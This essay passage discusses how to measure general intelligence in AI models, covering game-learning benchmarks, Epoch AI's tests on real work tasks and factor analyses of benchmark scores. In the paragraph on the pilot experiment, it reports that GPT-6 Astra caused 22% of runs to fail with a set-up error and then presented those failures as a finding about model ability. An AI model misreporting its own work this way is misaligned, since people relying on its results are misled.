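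Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. But that was before GPT-6, and later models improved from early to late attempts in *Learn2Play Bench*, which shows that they can learn a game through repeated play, at least over five or ten attempts.

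### A mathematician that couldn't play

Systems that do badly at learning new games can still do well at other things that seem to require general intelligence, so a poor result is not a reliable sign that a system lacks it. The most striking example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, as OpenAI points out.

The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, where removing any single line never splits the network into separate pieces. It states that every such network has a collection of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Graph theorists had tried to prove this for about half a century.

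The harness partly explains the 7.8% score, since the model came fairly close to the average human tester on the public games once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the model finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen. It also beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, although knowledge of the first *Slay the Spire* probably helped. A researcher who relied on the 7.8% score would have badly underestimated the model.

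But the proof isn't decisive evidence of general intelligence either. A chess program can beat every person alive and be unable to do anything else, and mathematics is like chess in some ways. The definitions are complete from the start, so a mathematician doesn't have to find out by trial and error what the objects do, and a proof is either right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been extraordinary at reasoning from known rules and mediocre at finding unknown ones. If so, its low game score would be a fairly accurate measure of how well it finds unknown rules, but a very poor measure of its other abilities.

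### A player that couldn't do the job

Failure at other work by a machine that learns new games well would matter more for the argument, because it would show that learning games isn't sufficient for general intelligence. In October 2026, Epoch AI published results for six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist of what Epoch expects from its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

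The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

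In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This is a failure of rule induction in the ordinary sense, because the failures had two possible causes and GPT-6 Astra didn't check whether its own set-up had caused them. Yet it had needed fewer moves than the median successful person to work out the rules of nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level.

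The models did worse at open-ended tasks than at clearly defined ones, and Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the models' weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. A house style is a kind of hidden rule, but unlike a game, a design task has no completed level to show that the designer got it right.

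A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score nearly the same on Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

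Two facts limit what "none" shows. In the October round, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail most of what remains. The standard is also the level of specialists whom Epoch chose for this work. Many well-educated adults would fail to meet it on their first day, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

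A new employee would probably improve over several months, though, and the study didn't test whether the models could. The results are good evidence that a model can learn small games better than people do and still be unreliable at work that involves judgment, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's score on a rule-finding test helps predict abilities the test doesn't measure. Several researchers have looked for a similar pattern in AI models by applying factor analysis to the models' benchmark scores.

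In 2023, David Ilić reported a very strong general factor in the scores of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. It accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% typical for people. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the results better than one. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models had learned in training.

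The general factor in these studies may come largely from differences in the models' size and training. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, AI models' scores on different tests could be correlated because a company that spends more on training usually gets better results on every test. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's training budget and something specific to the test, and that budgets have three times the standard deviation of the specific parts. The correlation between any two tests will be 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, but it will be zero among models with the same budget.

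Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of one another, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would. All three studies used text benchmarks, so they can't show whether the ability to learn an unfamiliar game correlates with the other abilities.

More recent results suggest that leading models have distinct strengths. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-5.6 Sol was close behind overall, with 162, despite doing so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The index doesn't test whether a general factor exists, because it gives each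 model a single overall number by design.

The correlation between people's scores on different mental tests may not hold for machines, because a company can train a model on a million puzzles and raise one score with little effect on the others. To find out what a game score predicts, researchers would need to test models from many companies, trained with similar amounts of computation, on tasks that none of the companies had prepared for.

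Some evidence suggests that ARC scores have been informative. Models without extended reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew much larger. OpenAI's first reasoning models did far better in late 2024, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this was an early sign of the useful coding agents that followed. The prediction was a good one, but it is a single example, and the foundation chose it itself.

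This would hardly work with ARC-AGI-3 for the best models of late 2026, because with the adapter they all score so close to 100% that the differences between their scores are too small to predict anything.

### Sampling all human games

Any fixed set of games may be too narrow a test, so researchers could try to sample from all games. In February 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues proposed in *AI GAMESTORE* testing AI on every game that people could invent and enjoy, which they call the "Multiverse of Human Games". A machine would show human-like general intelligence if it learned a representative sample of these games as well as a typical person does with the same amount of play.

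They mainly argue that people design games to practise skills they need in life, such as planning, cooperation and finding their way around. If so, the full range of games covers most of what human intelligence is for. They also want to weight games by how likely people are to create and share them, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives most weight to very simple environments that nobody would want to play.

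Ying and colleagues collected 7,500 entries from the App Store's most popular games in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews, then had a language model select those that would work as short browser games. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each. The researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game. They published 10 of the resulting 100 games and kept the rest hidden.

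In one study, 106 people each played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played the same games, but the games paused after every second of play while the models chose their next actions. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which near-zero scores lower much more than they lower an ordinary average. For example, a model that reached 20% of the human median on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would have an ordinary average of about 13% but a geometric mean of 7%. The actual results were similar. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human median on most of the others.

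The models did worst on games that depended on memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. The gap between models and people was about as large in puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause. The models came close to people mostly in games that relied heavily on only one ability, and fell further behind in games that combined more.

These results are probably well out of date. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in 2025, well before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3.

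The proposal uses popular games, which are full of the familiar symbols and conventions that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. The people in this experiment, whose average age was 39, had probably come across many similar games before. A good score would therefore show that a machine can use human culture as people do, which is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of general intelligence than to Chollet's.

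A constant supply of new games would also make it harder to prepare for the test, though a company could still prepare by generating similar games with the same method. Games may not cover everything important, however. Developers design commercial games mainly to be fun and to sell, and the selection left out games that take more than a few minutes or require specialist knowledge, such as poker. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first 100 games are mostly casual and cover only a small part of the range of games, and they want to add longer games and multiplayer games.

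Two minutes is also too short to separate learning a game from playing it. No person or model returned to a game in a later session, so the experiment can't show how much either would have improved with practice.
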